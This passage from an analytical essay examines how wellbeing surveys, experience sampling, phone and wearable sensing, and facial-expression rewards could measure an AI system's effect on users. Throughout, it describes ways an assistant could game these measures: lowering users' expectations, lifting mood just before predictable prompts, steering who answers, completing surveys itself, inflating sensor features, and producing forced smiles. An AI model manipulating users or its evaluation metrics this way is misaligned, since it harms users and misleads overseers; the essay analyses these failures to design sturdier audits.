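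The correction hardly changed how life satisfaction related to characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. It also greatly reduced measured inequality in wellbeing. Less than half of the variance in reported wellbeing was left after the researchers removed response errors and differences in scale use. An audit that counts very unhappy users could therefore include many people who just use low numbers. As a check, the researchers applied the same correction to people's ratings of their own height, which then agreed better with their height in feet and inches.

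The method depends on people seeing the circles alike and using the scale the same way for circles as for their lives. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that people's general habits with scales account for only about three fifths of the differences in scale use, so the correction is partial. Rating fictional people is closer to rating one's own life, but readers may imagine different details. In comments on the paper, Kaiser (2026) asks whether the results hold in other cultures and in traditional surveys, and what happens when an intervention changes people's scale use.

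That last question matters most for AI systems. Only about half of the variation in the shifter persisted over a typical gap of seven weeks, so people's use of the scale can change during a trial. An operator could give calibration questions to both groups in a randomised trial to see whether one version of a chatbot had changed how people use numbers. Questions about circles would not reveal that a chatbot had persuaded users to expect less from friendship, but questions about fictional people might. If users of one version rated the life of the same friendless character more highly than users of another did, the chatbot had probably changed their standards.

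### Do people re-set the scale as life improves?

*Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, an online forum post, describes a hypothetical person who rates their wellbeing 8 out of 10 and then has an experience that shows them how much better life can be. They now think of themselves as 8 out of 50, which would be 1.6 on a 0-to-10 scale, although their life has not got worse.

If people raise their standard for each score whenever their lives improve, surveys will miss much of the improvement. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* gives an invented example in which a programme raises people's average answer from 5 to 5.5. When asked afterwards to re-rate their earlier lives, they give an average of 3 instead of 5, so the gain would be 2.5 points rather than 0.5. The post proposes routinely asking for these second ratings, or measuring daily feelings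 instead, arguing that people have less scope to change their standards when rating concrete experiences.

Plant reviewed the fairly small body of evidence and found no strong reason to think that people's scales change much over time. Second ratings of the past are also open to doubt, since people may remember it as worse than it was in order to see progress. The American happiness figures fit either view. Economic growth may not have made people happier, or it may have done so while they came to expect more before calling themselves "very happy". People's behaviour might help to decide between these explanations. If a 6 now stands for a better job than it did 20 years ago, people who give their jobs a 6 should be less likely to quit than they used to be, provided quitting has not become easier or harder for other reasons.

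In a randomised trial, ordinary re-setting affects both groups, so it becomes a problem when one version of the system causes more of it. A chatbot that helped users discover what they were missing could benefit them without showing a gain. Second ratings would favour a chatbot that encouraged users to see their past as miserable.

### Question order, survey mode and non-response

Earlier questions can affect later answers. In *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (2012), the economist Angus Deaton found that asking political questions just before the ladder question lowered people's answers by more than the worst of the 2008 financial crisis had. Survey researchers have also long found that people tend to describe their lives more favourably to an interviewer than on a form they fill in alone. If an operator switches its survey from telephone interviews to an app between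 two versions of a chatbot, it may mistake the effect of the switch for an effect of the new version.

Few people who take a survey skip the life-satisfaction question, but many people never take the survey. If the 37% of users who reply average 7 and the rest would have averaged 6, the true average is about 6.4.

The OECD's 2025 guidelines cover question placement, phrasing and answer scales. They also cut the recommended core to three priority measures, which statistical offices can add to a survey more easily, and offer optional modules for each component of wellbeing. The main benefit is consistency, because a fixed questionnaire makes it more likely that a change in the average reflects a change in people's lives. However, the guidelines are for official surveys, whose respondents don't regularly talk to what is being evaluated, as they may when it is an AI system.

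### How an assistant could raise the answers

The ladder shows most clearly how an assistant might work on people's expectations, because it defines the top step as the best life possible for the person answering. A simple model of the answer is

answer = 10 × (life now − worst possible) ÷ (best possible − worst possible)

Suppose a user's life has a value of 60, where 0 is the worst life they can imagine and 100 is the best. Asked to rate their life between those extremes on a scale from 0 to 10, they answer 6. If an assistant convinces them that nothing above 80 is realistic for someone like them, they answer 7.5. That gain is more than twice the 0.66 points by which unemployed Americans fall short of otherwise similar people in Kaiser and Lepinteur's analysis. If the user were in a controlling relationship and a good assistant helped them see that life could reach 120, their answer would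 fall to 5, at least until they managed to leave, and the drop would count against the assistant. Real people don't do this calculation, and the life-satisfaction question doesn't refer to a best possible life, but expectations probably affect answers to both questions.

Mood is easier to influence. Deaton's result concerned a few fixed questions, whereas an assistant could choose the whole conversation before the survey. An operator that asked about life satisfaction at the end of a chat might well favour versions like the warmer ones in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which improved mood but not emotional health. The operator would do better to have an outside body send the question through another channel, at a time the assistant cannot predict.

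An assistant could still affect who replies. Suppose half of users are satisfied and average 8, the other half average 4, and 40% of each group normally respond, giving a survey average of 6. If the assistant encourages satisfied users to fill in the survey and their response rate rises to 60%, the average rises to 6.4, an increase of about 0.2 SD. This is harder to notice than the loss of unhappy users described earlier because no one has to leave the service. The remedy is to select people at random when they sign up and follow up with all of them, including those who have stopped using the system.

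Checking the answers against behaviour, as Kaiser and Oswald did, would catch some of these failures. If reported job satisfaction rises but people quit just as often, the rise is suspect. But an assistant that talked users into accepting a bad job would pass this check, because those users would report more satisfaction and also stay.

### Surveys completed by AI

Survey responses can serve as a check on an AI system only if they come from people. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that gave coherent answers to online surveys and passed his tests for inattentive and automated respondents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, then measured how common such responses might be. They gave respondents on seven survey platforms five tests that AI agents usually failed and people usually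 passed. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person.

These figures may include people who looked up answers or pasted in text, so they are not a direct count of AI agents. Sophisticated agents could also have gone unnoticed, but Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely to be common. An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that evaded them, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid $1.

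Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's work overstates the danger and confuses separate risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study that found text probably written by AI in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16% of responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study, supplied its detection tool, and employs one of Rothschild's co-authors. Still, the results suggest that the problem depends heavily on where respondents are recruited.

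Even a moderate share of AI-generated responses could shift average life satisfaction by more than a chatbot does. If 10% of responses came from AI agents that averaged 7.5, and people averaged 6.5, the overall average would rise by 0.1 points, or about 0.05 SD. Surveys could also undercount very dissatisfied people, since the models in Powdthavee's study rarely predicted very low satisfaction. If a fifth of responses came from agents that never gave such answers, the measured share of very dissatisfied people would fall by a fifth.

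A company that surveys its own users, as Anthropic has done, knows which accounts are real but has less control over who answers. People increasingly let assistants handle their email and forms, so an assistant might fill in the questionnaire about its own effect on its user. A more capable version would probably do this more often, so if users were randomly assigned to different versions, the resulting difference in answers would look like an effect on wellbeing. Interviewing a smaller sample by telephone or in person would make it much harder for an assistant to answer, but would cost more per response.

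## Experience sampling

A life-satisfaction question asks people to sum up years of their lives in one number, so an assistant that changes their expectations may change their answer. In experience sampling, people report only how they feel at the moment they are asked, many times over, and the researcher combines the reports.

### From random prompts to a daily average

*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) analysed 1,725,994 experience-sampling reports from 33,391 employed Americans, or about 52 each. Participants told a phone app when they usually woke and went to sleep, and how many prompts they wanted a day (three by default). Each day, the app divided their waking hours into that many intervals and asked "How do you feel right now?" at a random moment in each. They answered on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good".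 In many studies, participants also report what they are doing, which shows which activities go with feeling better or worse.

Researchers want an average in which each activity counts in proportion to the time it takes:

day average = sum of (hours × rating) ÷ waking hours

Suppose a person feels 5 out of 10 during 8 hours at work, 4 during 2 hours of commuting and 7 during 6 hours at home. Their average for the day, weighted by time, is (40 + 8 + 42) ÷ 16, or about 5.6. If prompts arrive at random times, about half come at work and an eighth during the commute, so over many days the plain average of the answers comes close to 5.6 without any further weighting.

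*New developments in Experience Sampling Methodology* (Tuerlinckx, Kuppens and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that error accounts for 27% to 50% of the variation in single answers. But Scollon reports that a person's average over many prompts typically has a reliability in the .90s, well above that of a single life-satisfaction question. Prompts also miss most short episodes. If a 16-hour day is split into three equal intervals with one prompt in each, an hour of acute distress has about a 19% chance of containing a prompt. An average over many users still counts such hours in proportion to how often they occur, but the method is a poor way to find a particular person in crisis.

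The Day Reconstruction Method, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published in 2004, produces a similar average from a single sitting. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or a meeting, and record where they were, how long each episode lasted and how they felt. The researcher then applies the formula above. The questionnaire takes about an hour to complete, so some researchers use a shorter version in which people list every episode but rate only a random few.

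Scollon describes a study that directly compared experience sampling with day reconstruction and found correlations of about .60 over the course of a day, before any correction for noise. These figures may be too high, since answering prompts may have helped people remember how they had felt. Day reconstruction interrupts nobody and covers hours when the phone was out of reach, but it relies on memory, and an assistant that talked through the day with its user each evening could influence what the user remembered.

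### What momentary feelings and life judgements each miss

In Killingsworth's data, the logarithm of household income correlated at .17 with life satisfaction but only .09 with momentary feeling. People may well think of their salary when judging their lives, but it is rarely on their minds at a random moment. Momentary reports also reflect things that people may ignore when judging their lives, such as a headache or a tedious afternoon.

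Experience samples can also miss what people later care about. Scollon describes a study that tracked students before, during and after a spring break. Their memories of the holiday, rather than their feelings during it, predicted whether they wanted another like it. Whether users want to return to a chatbot may likewise be a poor indicator of how they felt while using it.

The wording of the question also affects what researchers find. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth found that it kept rising well beyond $200,000. Kahneman and Killingsworth then re-analysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reports that happiness levels off only among the least happy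 15% to 20% of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, and the latter was not significantly different from zero. Around the middle, happiness rose steadily across the income range, and at the 85th percentile it rose faster above $100,000.

Kahneman and Deaton missed the gains among happier people because their survey asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day. At high incomes, the average score for positive feelings was 89% of the maximum, which left little room to register improvement. A developer who asked users a yes-or-no question about whether they felt happy could also miss improvements among those who were already happy.

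Rohrer and Wenz (2024) object in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions* that these patterns do not show how money affects any individual. The least happy people earning $200,000 are not the same people who were least happy on $80,000 and then got a pay rise. Random assignment would solve only part of this problem in a chatbot trial, because the 15th percentile of happiness could stay the same while some users recovered and others became miserable and took their place.

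All these differences are small. Median happiness at incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by about five points on a 100-point scale. If the relationship is the same across this range, a one-point difference in happiness corresponds to an income about 75% higher.

### How many prompts people answer

A meta-analysis of health behaviour research, *Understanding health behaviours in context*, combined 348 estimates and found that people answered 81.4% of prompts on average. Rates vary widely between studies. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer*, a meta-analysis from September 2026, found an average of 78.6% but estimates that the rate in a new study could fall between 49% and 93%. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, published in November 2026, 626 adults in four European countries answered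 63.4% of prompts. They were less likely to respond at weekends, and less likely to respond to randomly timed prompts than to those that followed a spell of sitting or walking.

Published response rates can overstate how often participants answer. Of 48 studies in *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research*, 13 had dropped some participants from the analysis, often because they answered too few prompts. The median response rate of 72% in Killingsworth's data counts only prompts between a person's first and last answers, so prompts missed after someone quits do not lower it.

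These rates also leave out people who never join. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, 62% of eligible students took part, and they answered 77% of prompts on average. The researchers therefore received about 48% of the answers they would have had if every eligible student had joined and answered every prompt. Students who had attempted suicide in the previous year had about a quarter of the odds of taking part, equivalent to a participation rate of roughly 30% instead of 62%. In the same way, an audit of a chatbot could easily miss the people whose answers matter most.

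Participants in long studies answer fewer prompts as time goes on. In *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* (Howard and Lamb, 2023), the response rate among 196 students fell from 88.9% to 70%. *Mapping Methodological Variation in Experience-Sampling Research From Design to Data Analysis* (Peeters, Van Den Noortgate and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 162 recent studies and found a median length of only 10 days. Most of those studies recruited whoever was easy to reach, and in 2021 Killingsworth knew of no experience-sampling study with a representative sample.

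### When people skip prompts because they feel bad

Missed prompts would do little harm if they were unrelated to mood, but people may ignore a prompt because of how they feel. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* gives the example of someone in the middle of a marital dispute. Many missed prompts also have ordinary causes. Adolescents in *In the moment, out of reach* mostly missed early prompts because they were asleep and late-morning ones because they were at school.

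Suppose a user feels 7 for 80% of the day and 3 for the rest, an average of 6.2. If the user answers 85% of prompts in the good hours and 55% in the bad ones, overall compliance is 79%, which looks perfectly normal. The average answer is then

(0.80 × 0.85 × 7 + 0.20 × 0.55 × 3) ÷ 0.79 = 6.44

The error of 0.24 points would cancel out in a comparison of two chatbot versions if it were the same for both, but not if one version made unhappy users more likely to ignore their phones.

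Researchers can't observe how people felt when they missed a prompt, but late answers give some indication. Eisele, Vachon and colleagues (2021) pooled nine studies with 1,528 participants in *Reported Affect Changes as a Function of Response Delay*. The longer people took to respond, the less positive and more negative the feelings they reported. People who did not respond at all may have felt even worse.

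By contrast, *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, an August 2026 study of psychotherapy outpatients, found that suicidal thoughts in earlier answers did not predict which prompts participants missed. Participants answered 85% of prompts. This is reassuring about lasting distress but is weaker evidence about sudden distress, because the test would not detect someone whose mood collapsed after one prompt and who then ignored the next.

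### Whether repeated asking changes the answers

People change how they answer as a study goes on. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) shows that the time 706 American adults took to complete a prompt fell by 32% over a week. Some of this drop is harmless practice, but the paper also cites a study in which the share of suspiciously fast responses rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts.

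Some studies also find that people report stronger negative feelings at first than later, for no apparent reason. A company that began sampling on the day it launched a new chatbot might mistake this decline for a benefit of the chatbot.

The evidence that prompts change mood itself is mixed. In *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues randomly assigned 151 students to three, six or nine prompts a day for two weeks. Positive feelings declined and answers became less varied. If the prompts were the cause, one would expect larger changes in students who were prompted more often, but the study did not consistently find this. In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024) assigned 313 students to three or nine prompts a day for a week and found no overall trend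 in mood in either group. They note that most earlier studies had also found no change in positive or negative feelings.

Repeatedly reporting emotions may affect some people more than others. In a two-week study that Scollon describes, depressed participants became less happy when they reported their emotions more often, while others became happier. But among people with suicidal thoughts, *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* found no change in mood or suicidal thinking as the prompts accumulated.

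Prompts probably have little effect on most people's average mood. Any effect they have is a greater problem when a company compares users before and after an update than when it compares two randomly assigned groups.

### Prompts that appear only inside an app

A chatbot company could save money by using its own app to ask users how they feel. People do answer more often when prompted while already using their device. In *Side Effects of Experience-Sampling Protocols*, Reiter, Sakel and colleagues sent 395 people prompts either at a scheduled time or when they next used their phone after that time. People answered about 55% of the prompts that waited for phone use and 32% of the scheduled ones, and reported similar moods in both cases. But people use their phones throughout the day, while in-app prompts sample only the time they spend with the product being evaluated.

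A hypothetical user is awake for 16 hours and rates each hour from 0 to 10. The table compares the current version of a chatbot with two possible replacements.

| Version | Time in the app | Rest of the waking day | In-app score | Day average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 hour at 7 | 15 hours at 5 | 7.0 | 5.125 |
| More absorbing | 3 hours at 7.2 | 13 hours at 4.5 | 7.2 | 5.01 |
| Quicker | 0.5 hours at 6.8 | 15.5 hours at 5.3 | 6.8 | 5.35 |

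For the more absorbing version, the day average is (3 × 7.2 + 13 × 4.5) ÷ 16, or about 5.0. The in-app score rises by 0.2 points while the user's day gets worse. The quicker version, which solves the user's problem and lets them get on with other things, lowers the in-app score but improves the day. A release gate based on in-app prompts would wrongly choose the more absorbing version.

The absorbing version does not have to make any particular hour worse. The 15 hours outside the app originally added up to 75 points, and the remaining 13 add up to 58.5. If those 13 hours feel the same as before, the two hours that the app displaced, perhaps dinner with friends, must have averaged 8.25.

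### What randomly timed prompts would prevent

An outside body that prompted users at random moments throughout the day would remove the error in the table, because most prompts would arrive when the app was closed. It would also stop the operator from choosing when to ask. If a user feels 5 for 12 waking hours and 7 for the other four, the average for the day is 5.5, but an operator that sent every prompt during the better hours would record a 7. This could happen without intent to deceive, for example if a program adjusted the timing to get more replies and people replied more often when relaxed.

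Random timing also removes most of the reward for lifting mood just before a prompt. Suppose an assistant can tell a joke that lifts mood by 1 point for ten minutes. If it can predict the day's four prompts, it can tell a joke just before each and raise the score by 1 point. The jokes improve only 40 of the day's 960 waking minutes, so the day's average mood rises by 0.04. If the assistant cannot predict the prompts, four jokes raise the expected score by the same 0.04.

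The assistant must be unable to predict the prompts, though. Killingsworth's procedure guarantees one prompt per interval. With three equal intervals, each lasts 5 hours and 20 minutes, so an assistant that could read the phone's notifications and had seen no prompt in the first five hours of an interval could predict that one would arrive within 20 minutes. Drawing each prompt time independently from the whole day would avoid this, although some prompts would arrive close together. Sending prompts to a separate device would be safer still.

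An outside body that sends the prompts cannot make people answer them. A version of an AI system that kept unhappy users too absorbed to notice a prompt would still score higher, because their low ratings would be missing. Random timing also would not reveal that users had learned to rate the same feeling a 7 instead of a 6.

Randomly timed prompts also don't stop a system from favouring momentary relief over slower benefits. For example, a user might have been avoiding a pile of unpaid bills. One assistant provides pleasant distraction, and the user's mood averages 5.2 every day. Another helps the user go through the bills, which lowers the average to 4.6 for two weeks and then raises it to 5.4. In a study of the typical 10 days, the first assistant would score 0.6 points higher. The second assistant's average since the start would overtake the first's only after eight weeks, when many participants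 would be answering fewer prompts. The outside body could instead prompt people for a few days at the start and again some months later. This delayed follow-up would show the benefit without asking anyone to answer prompts for the whole period.

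## Passive sensing by phones, wearables and cameras

Experience sampling works only if people answer prompts on their phones. Passive sensing uses data their devices already record, so it can cover hours when people would ignore a prompt.

### From sensor readings to a score

*StudentLife* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes one of the first complete systems. Its Android app collected raw signals from the phone's motion sensor, microphone, light sensor, GPS and Bluetooth, and turned them into features, which are summaries of behaviour. The app labelled the user's activity every two seconds, for example as walking or stationary. It counted a ten-minute period as active if enough labels showed movement, then added up the active periods each day. To detect conversation, it split sound into 15-millisecond frames and identified human speech without recording the words. It estimated sleep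 duration to within about half an hour, using darkness, silence, stillness and whether the phone was locked. Later systems also use calls, screen unlocks and heart rate.

Researchers then train a model to use these features, much as they do with tweets, to predict participants' answers to questionnaires about mood or symptoms. The model can score new people from their sensor data alone.

Missing data causes problems at every stage. Apple's health records, for instance, do not show whether someone was inactive or had taken the device off (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, *OpenMHC*, 2026). A person who spends a miserable weekend in bed with their watch on the charger may look well rested, or may drop out of the data.

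### Errors in the labels

*Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults* argues that phone sensing helps to overcome the biases of self-report, such as faulty memory and the wish to make a good impression. This is true for measures of behaviour such as step counts, which don't depend on anyone's memory, but not for a wellbeing score computed from them, because the model that computes the score was trained on self-reports.

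Suppose each label is a person's true state plus a reporting error. With enough data, a well-fitted model predicts the average label for each pattern of behaviour:

score = average true state + average reporting error, among people with that pattern

Averaging cancels out random errors in self-reports, but not errors that many people share. If night-shift workers understate their stress by one point because their colleagues admire toughness, a model trained on their answers will learn to associate daytime sleep with stress levels that are one point too low. It will then underestimate the stress of night workers who have never filled in a questionnaire. Checking the model against more self-reports would not reveal the mistake, because they would contain the same error.

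Most of the studies below predict symptoms of depression, which don't fully measure wellbeing. A person without such symptoms may still be lonely or think their life is going badly.

### Students, app users and later years

The StudentLife study followed 48 students in one programming class at Dartmouth College for a ten-week term. Students who slept less had more symptoms of depression (a correlation of −0.38 at the end of term), and students who were around more daytime conversations reported less stress (−0.52 at the start). Those around longer evening conversations scored higher on a questionnaire about purpose, relationships and self-esteem (0.36).

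These results encouraged a lot of later work, but significant correlations in such a small study tend to be overestimates. With about 38 students completing the final questionnaires, only correlations stronger than about 0.32 were statistically significant. A true correlation of 0.2 could therefore appear among the findings only if chance had inflated it. Wang and colleagues also tested many combinations of features, times of day and questionnaires, which made chance findings more likely. They found no significant link between conversation and loneliness, although one might expect that link most.

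Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, tested whether location data predict depression as well outside a campus as on one. They computed 170 features, such as distance travelled and time at home, for 57 students at one university and for 5,262 American users of MindDoc, a mood-tracking app. Given one student with at least mild depression and one without, the best model picked out the depressed student 82% of the time. Among the app users the figure was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions from age, sex and other demographic details were slightly better, at 59%.

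Müller and colleagues trained a new model for each sample, so the low figure does not come from applying a model trained on students to other people. Location was less informative in the larger group, even though 69% of the app users were women and 60% were aged 18 to 25. One likely reason is that students at one university share timetables and places, so an unusual day stands out. Among adults more broadly, someone who stays at home may be depressed, but they may also have flu, be looking after a baby or be working from home. Training separate models for groups of similar people did not help, as their average accuracy was 52%.

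A model intended for wide use must also work on people and years it was not trained on. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected phone and Fitbit data from 497 undergraduates at one American university over four spring terms, from 2018 to 2021. They tested 18 methods of detecting whether a student reported at least mild symptoms. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers for students with symptoms and the share for those without, so guessing scores 0.5.

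| Training data | Test data | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 80% of each student's term | Rest of the same term | 0.691 |
| Three of the years | The remaining year | 0.547 |
| Years before the pandemic, or after it began | The other two years | 0.528 |
| One year of returning students' data | The same students in another year | 0.573 |

The method that scored 0.691 when trained and tested on data from the same year scored 0.502 on a year left out of training. Among 100 students with symptoms and 100 without, the method that did best on left-out years would classify about 109 correctly, compared with 100 by guessing.

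The within-year figure probably overstates how well the model works, because the same students appear in the training and test data. In a separate test, a simple program given 50 days of data from each student identified the right student 46% of the time, out of 705 possibilities. A model may therefore do well partly by recognising students and repeating their earlier answers. The pandemic also changed what the features meant. Daily steps nearly halved in the 2020 and 2021 data, so a step count that suggested withdrawal in 2019 might have been normal a year later. A widely used AI system could also change daily habits, and a model trained before its launch might misinterpret the change.

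### Large models trained on wearable data

Newer models learn mostly from recordings without labels, which are far more plentiful than labelled ones. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) presents an Apple model trained on data from 162,000 people, which did especially well at tasks related to behaviour, such as predicting sleep. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's SensorFM, which was trained on data from five million people. SensorFM learns by filling in hidden parts of a recording, which requires it to pick up regularities in people's physiology and daily routines. Researchers then keep the model fixed and fit a simple formula that turns its internal summary of a person's data into a prediction.

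SensorFM beat models using hand-designed features on 34 of 35 tasks, eight of which concerned mental health. It beat predictions from demographic details alone on 24 of 30. But these tests fitted the formulas to some participants and checked them on others from the same studies. Narayanswamy and colleagues caution that the model may not transfer to other companies' devices, and that detecting differences between people is different from tracking changes in one person.

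Schuetz and colleagues compared several such models on data from 11,894 users of a heart-health app. They rebuilt Apple's model and an earlier Google one because the companies had not released them. The baseline was a simple linear model that used age, sex, body mass index and basic summaries of the sensor data. Compared with this baseline, the Google design reduced error by 27% on vital signs and blood tests, but by only 1.6% on mental wellbeing, with an uncertainty range from 4.2% worse to 7.2% better. Apple's design did slightly worse than the baseline, though in 63% of cases it had too little data and the researchers used the baseline's prediction instead. Gemini language models also generally did worse than the simpler methods.

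The rebuilt models may be weaker than the originals, and half of the participants contributed about a week of data or less. Still, the same model did much better on blood tests than on mental wellbeing. Larger models may eventually do as well on wellbeing, but no result so far shows that they can track it reliably across years, devices and populations.

### Differences between people and changes within them

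A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot helped needs to detect changes, and a model can look accurate without detecting any. Suppose people's average moods have an SD of 1.5 points, and each person's mood also varies around their own average with an SD of 1.5. A program that always predicts a person's usual mood will correlate with their actual mood at

1.5 ÷ √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 0.71

That would be an impressive result for a sensing study, yet if a chatbot made everyone a point happier, the predictions would not move.

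*Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* measured how much phone sensor data improves predictions of a person's current feelings based on their usual mood. The sensor data significantly improved predictions of negative feelings but not of positive ones, and usual mood accounted for much of the models' accuracy. The paper concludes that phone sensing should for now supplement repeated questions rather than replace them.

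Models can use sensor data to predict people's feelings with some accuracy, even for people they were not trained on. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* trained models on 195 people with depression and tested them on 50 others. The models did better than chance on 12 of 15 questions about feelings, motivation and pleasure, generally using at least two hours of data. But a developer would need models that do much better than chance to detect the small effects that chatbots usually have.

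### Raising steps, sleep and conversation

One advantage of sensor data over text as feedback on a chatbot is that the chatbot does not write any of it. But the chatbot can still affect the data by influencing what people do, which the sensor features summarize.

StudentLife's conversation detector registers speech near the phone without identifying the speaker, so a lonely user's evening chats with a voice assistant might count as company. Suppose one SD of conversation is 1.5 hours a day, and a model adds 0.3 SD to predicted wellbeing for each extra SD. An assistant that talked for 1.5 hours a day would raise the score by 0.3 SD, slightly more than the breakup chatbot's measured effect on distress, even if the user never met anyone. An assistant could also raise the app's estimate of sleep by persuading people to leave their phones in a dark, quiet drawer from nine in the evening.

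Some of these behaviours may well be good for people, and a chatbot that got its users to sleep properly could deserve a higher score. But the model would score a walk someone enjoyed the same as one they took to stop an assistant nagging them. It could also lower the score for real improvements. If an assistant helped a new father find a job he could do from home, he would travel less and meet fewer people, and a model trained on students might classify this as depression.

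The same sensed behavior can be associated with both better and worse outcomes. At Dartmouth, students who moved around more inside buildings during the day tended to be less lonely (r = −0.33) but to have lower overall grades (r = −0.38).

An assistant could raise the score more easily if it could see it. Narayanswamy and colleagues gave SensorFM's predictions to an AI health assistant, and clinicians rated its summaries as more relevant and better personalised. That is a sensible use of the predictions. But if the developer also rewarded the assistant when users' predicted health improved, the assistant would have a reason to influence the predictions and could keep checking which attempts worked.

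### What faces and voices reveal

Cameras and microphones seem to measure emotion more directly, since they can record signs such as smiles and raised voices. In a 2019 review of the evidence on faces, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals. The same expression can also accompany different emotions, and a scowl may simply be a sign of concentration.

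Other researchers think facial expressions are more informative than this. Alan Cowen and colleagues reported in 2021 that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world, based on 6 million videos from 144 countries. This is good evidence that faces respond to events in regular ways, but it does not show what the people in the videos felt, because nobody asked them and the program had learned to label expressions from human raters.

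Both findings can be true, since a link may hold on average and still be a poor guide to any one person. Even a population average is easily shifted by things other than wellbeing. Suppose people smile during 20% of the minutes when they are happy and 10% of the rest. If they are happy 60% of the time, a camera will record smiles in 16% of minutes, and if they become happy 70% of the time, that rises only to 17%. A chatbot could produce the same rise by telling enough jokes to add one smiling minute in every hundred.

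Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the medical exception does not cover monitoring general wellbeing, so an employer could not use webcams to check whether a new AI assistant was making staff happier. The guidelines apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it does not cover sentiment analysis of written messages. Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk.

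### Rewarding a machine for smiles

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used people's facial reactions to train a program that draws simple sketches of things such as cats and crabs. In a pilot with seven people, contented expressions correlated with higher ratings of the sketches (0.58) and looks of concentration with lower ones (−0.58). The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches through their webcams, and trained the program to produce sketches that would get more smiles and fewer frowns.

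The retrained version produced significantly more amusement and less sadness in new viewers who did not know which version had made each drawing. When people chose between drawings from the two versions, they preferred the retrained one 2,843 times and the original 1,770 times. The preference test matters most because it shows that the drawings had improved by a standard other than the one used in training.

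The reward was still unreliable. People smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures and at their own faces on the screen, and one beamed at a scribble. Jaques and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people often smile when frustrated. Viewers' expressions also became sadder as they saw more sketches. The retrained program seems to have learned to draw the big, smiling cat faces that people like, which is harmless in a drawing program. It had only a few hundred reactions to learn from and could change only the drawing, so it had few other ways to make people smile.

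In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using this recognition as the basic reward for superintelligent machines. He saw some of the dangers. He warned against maximising average happiness, because this might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people, and he wanted machines to predict people's future happiness as well as respond to their present expressions.

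The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a drug that made everyone look happy, or vast numbers of tiny mannequins, would satisfy such a machine. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that an intelligent machine would come to associate happiness with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, much as a baby's liking for its mother's smile grows into love for her. When Yudkowsky later asked whether the machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that any superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would not mistake a picture for a person. He added that he had since revised the design so that the machine would keep learning what happiness looks like, guided by people's agreement.

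*Magical Categories*, by Yudkowsky, gives two replies. First, training examples do not determine how a machine will classify things unlike any of them. Photographs of smiling and frowning people fit a rule that counts only living faces, but they also fit a rule that counts any smiling shape. People find the right rule obvious because they already know what they want from it. Second, even perfect recognition would not be enough. A weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would appear to work, but a sufficiently powerful one could fix people's faces into permanent smiles. He thinks the revised design would fail in a similar way, because the machine could manufacture things that expressed agreement.

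Hibbard's answer about accuracy partly meets the first reply. Better recognition should prevent crude mistakes such as counting a drawing as a person, although a system that works well on ordinary faces may still fail on whatever a powerful optimiser produces. His answer does not meet the second reply, because even an accurate system would count a forced smile on a real face as a smile. An intelligent machine's understanding of what makes people happy would not solve this problem either. If its reward still depends on expressions, that understanding gives it no reason to avoid producing forced smiles.

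Hibbard's later papers replaced expressions of happiness with long-term life satisfaction as the AI's goal. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) calls the smiley-face argument moot but concedes that an AI with the new goal would change people to make them easier to satisfy. This doesn't require superintelligence or control over people's faces, since an ordinary chatbot could lower its users' standards.

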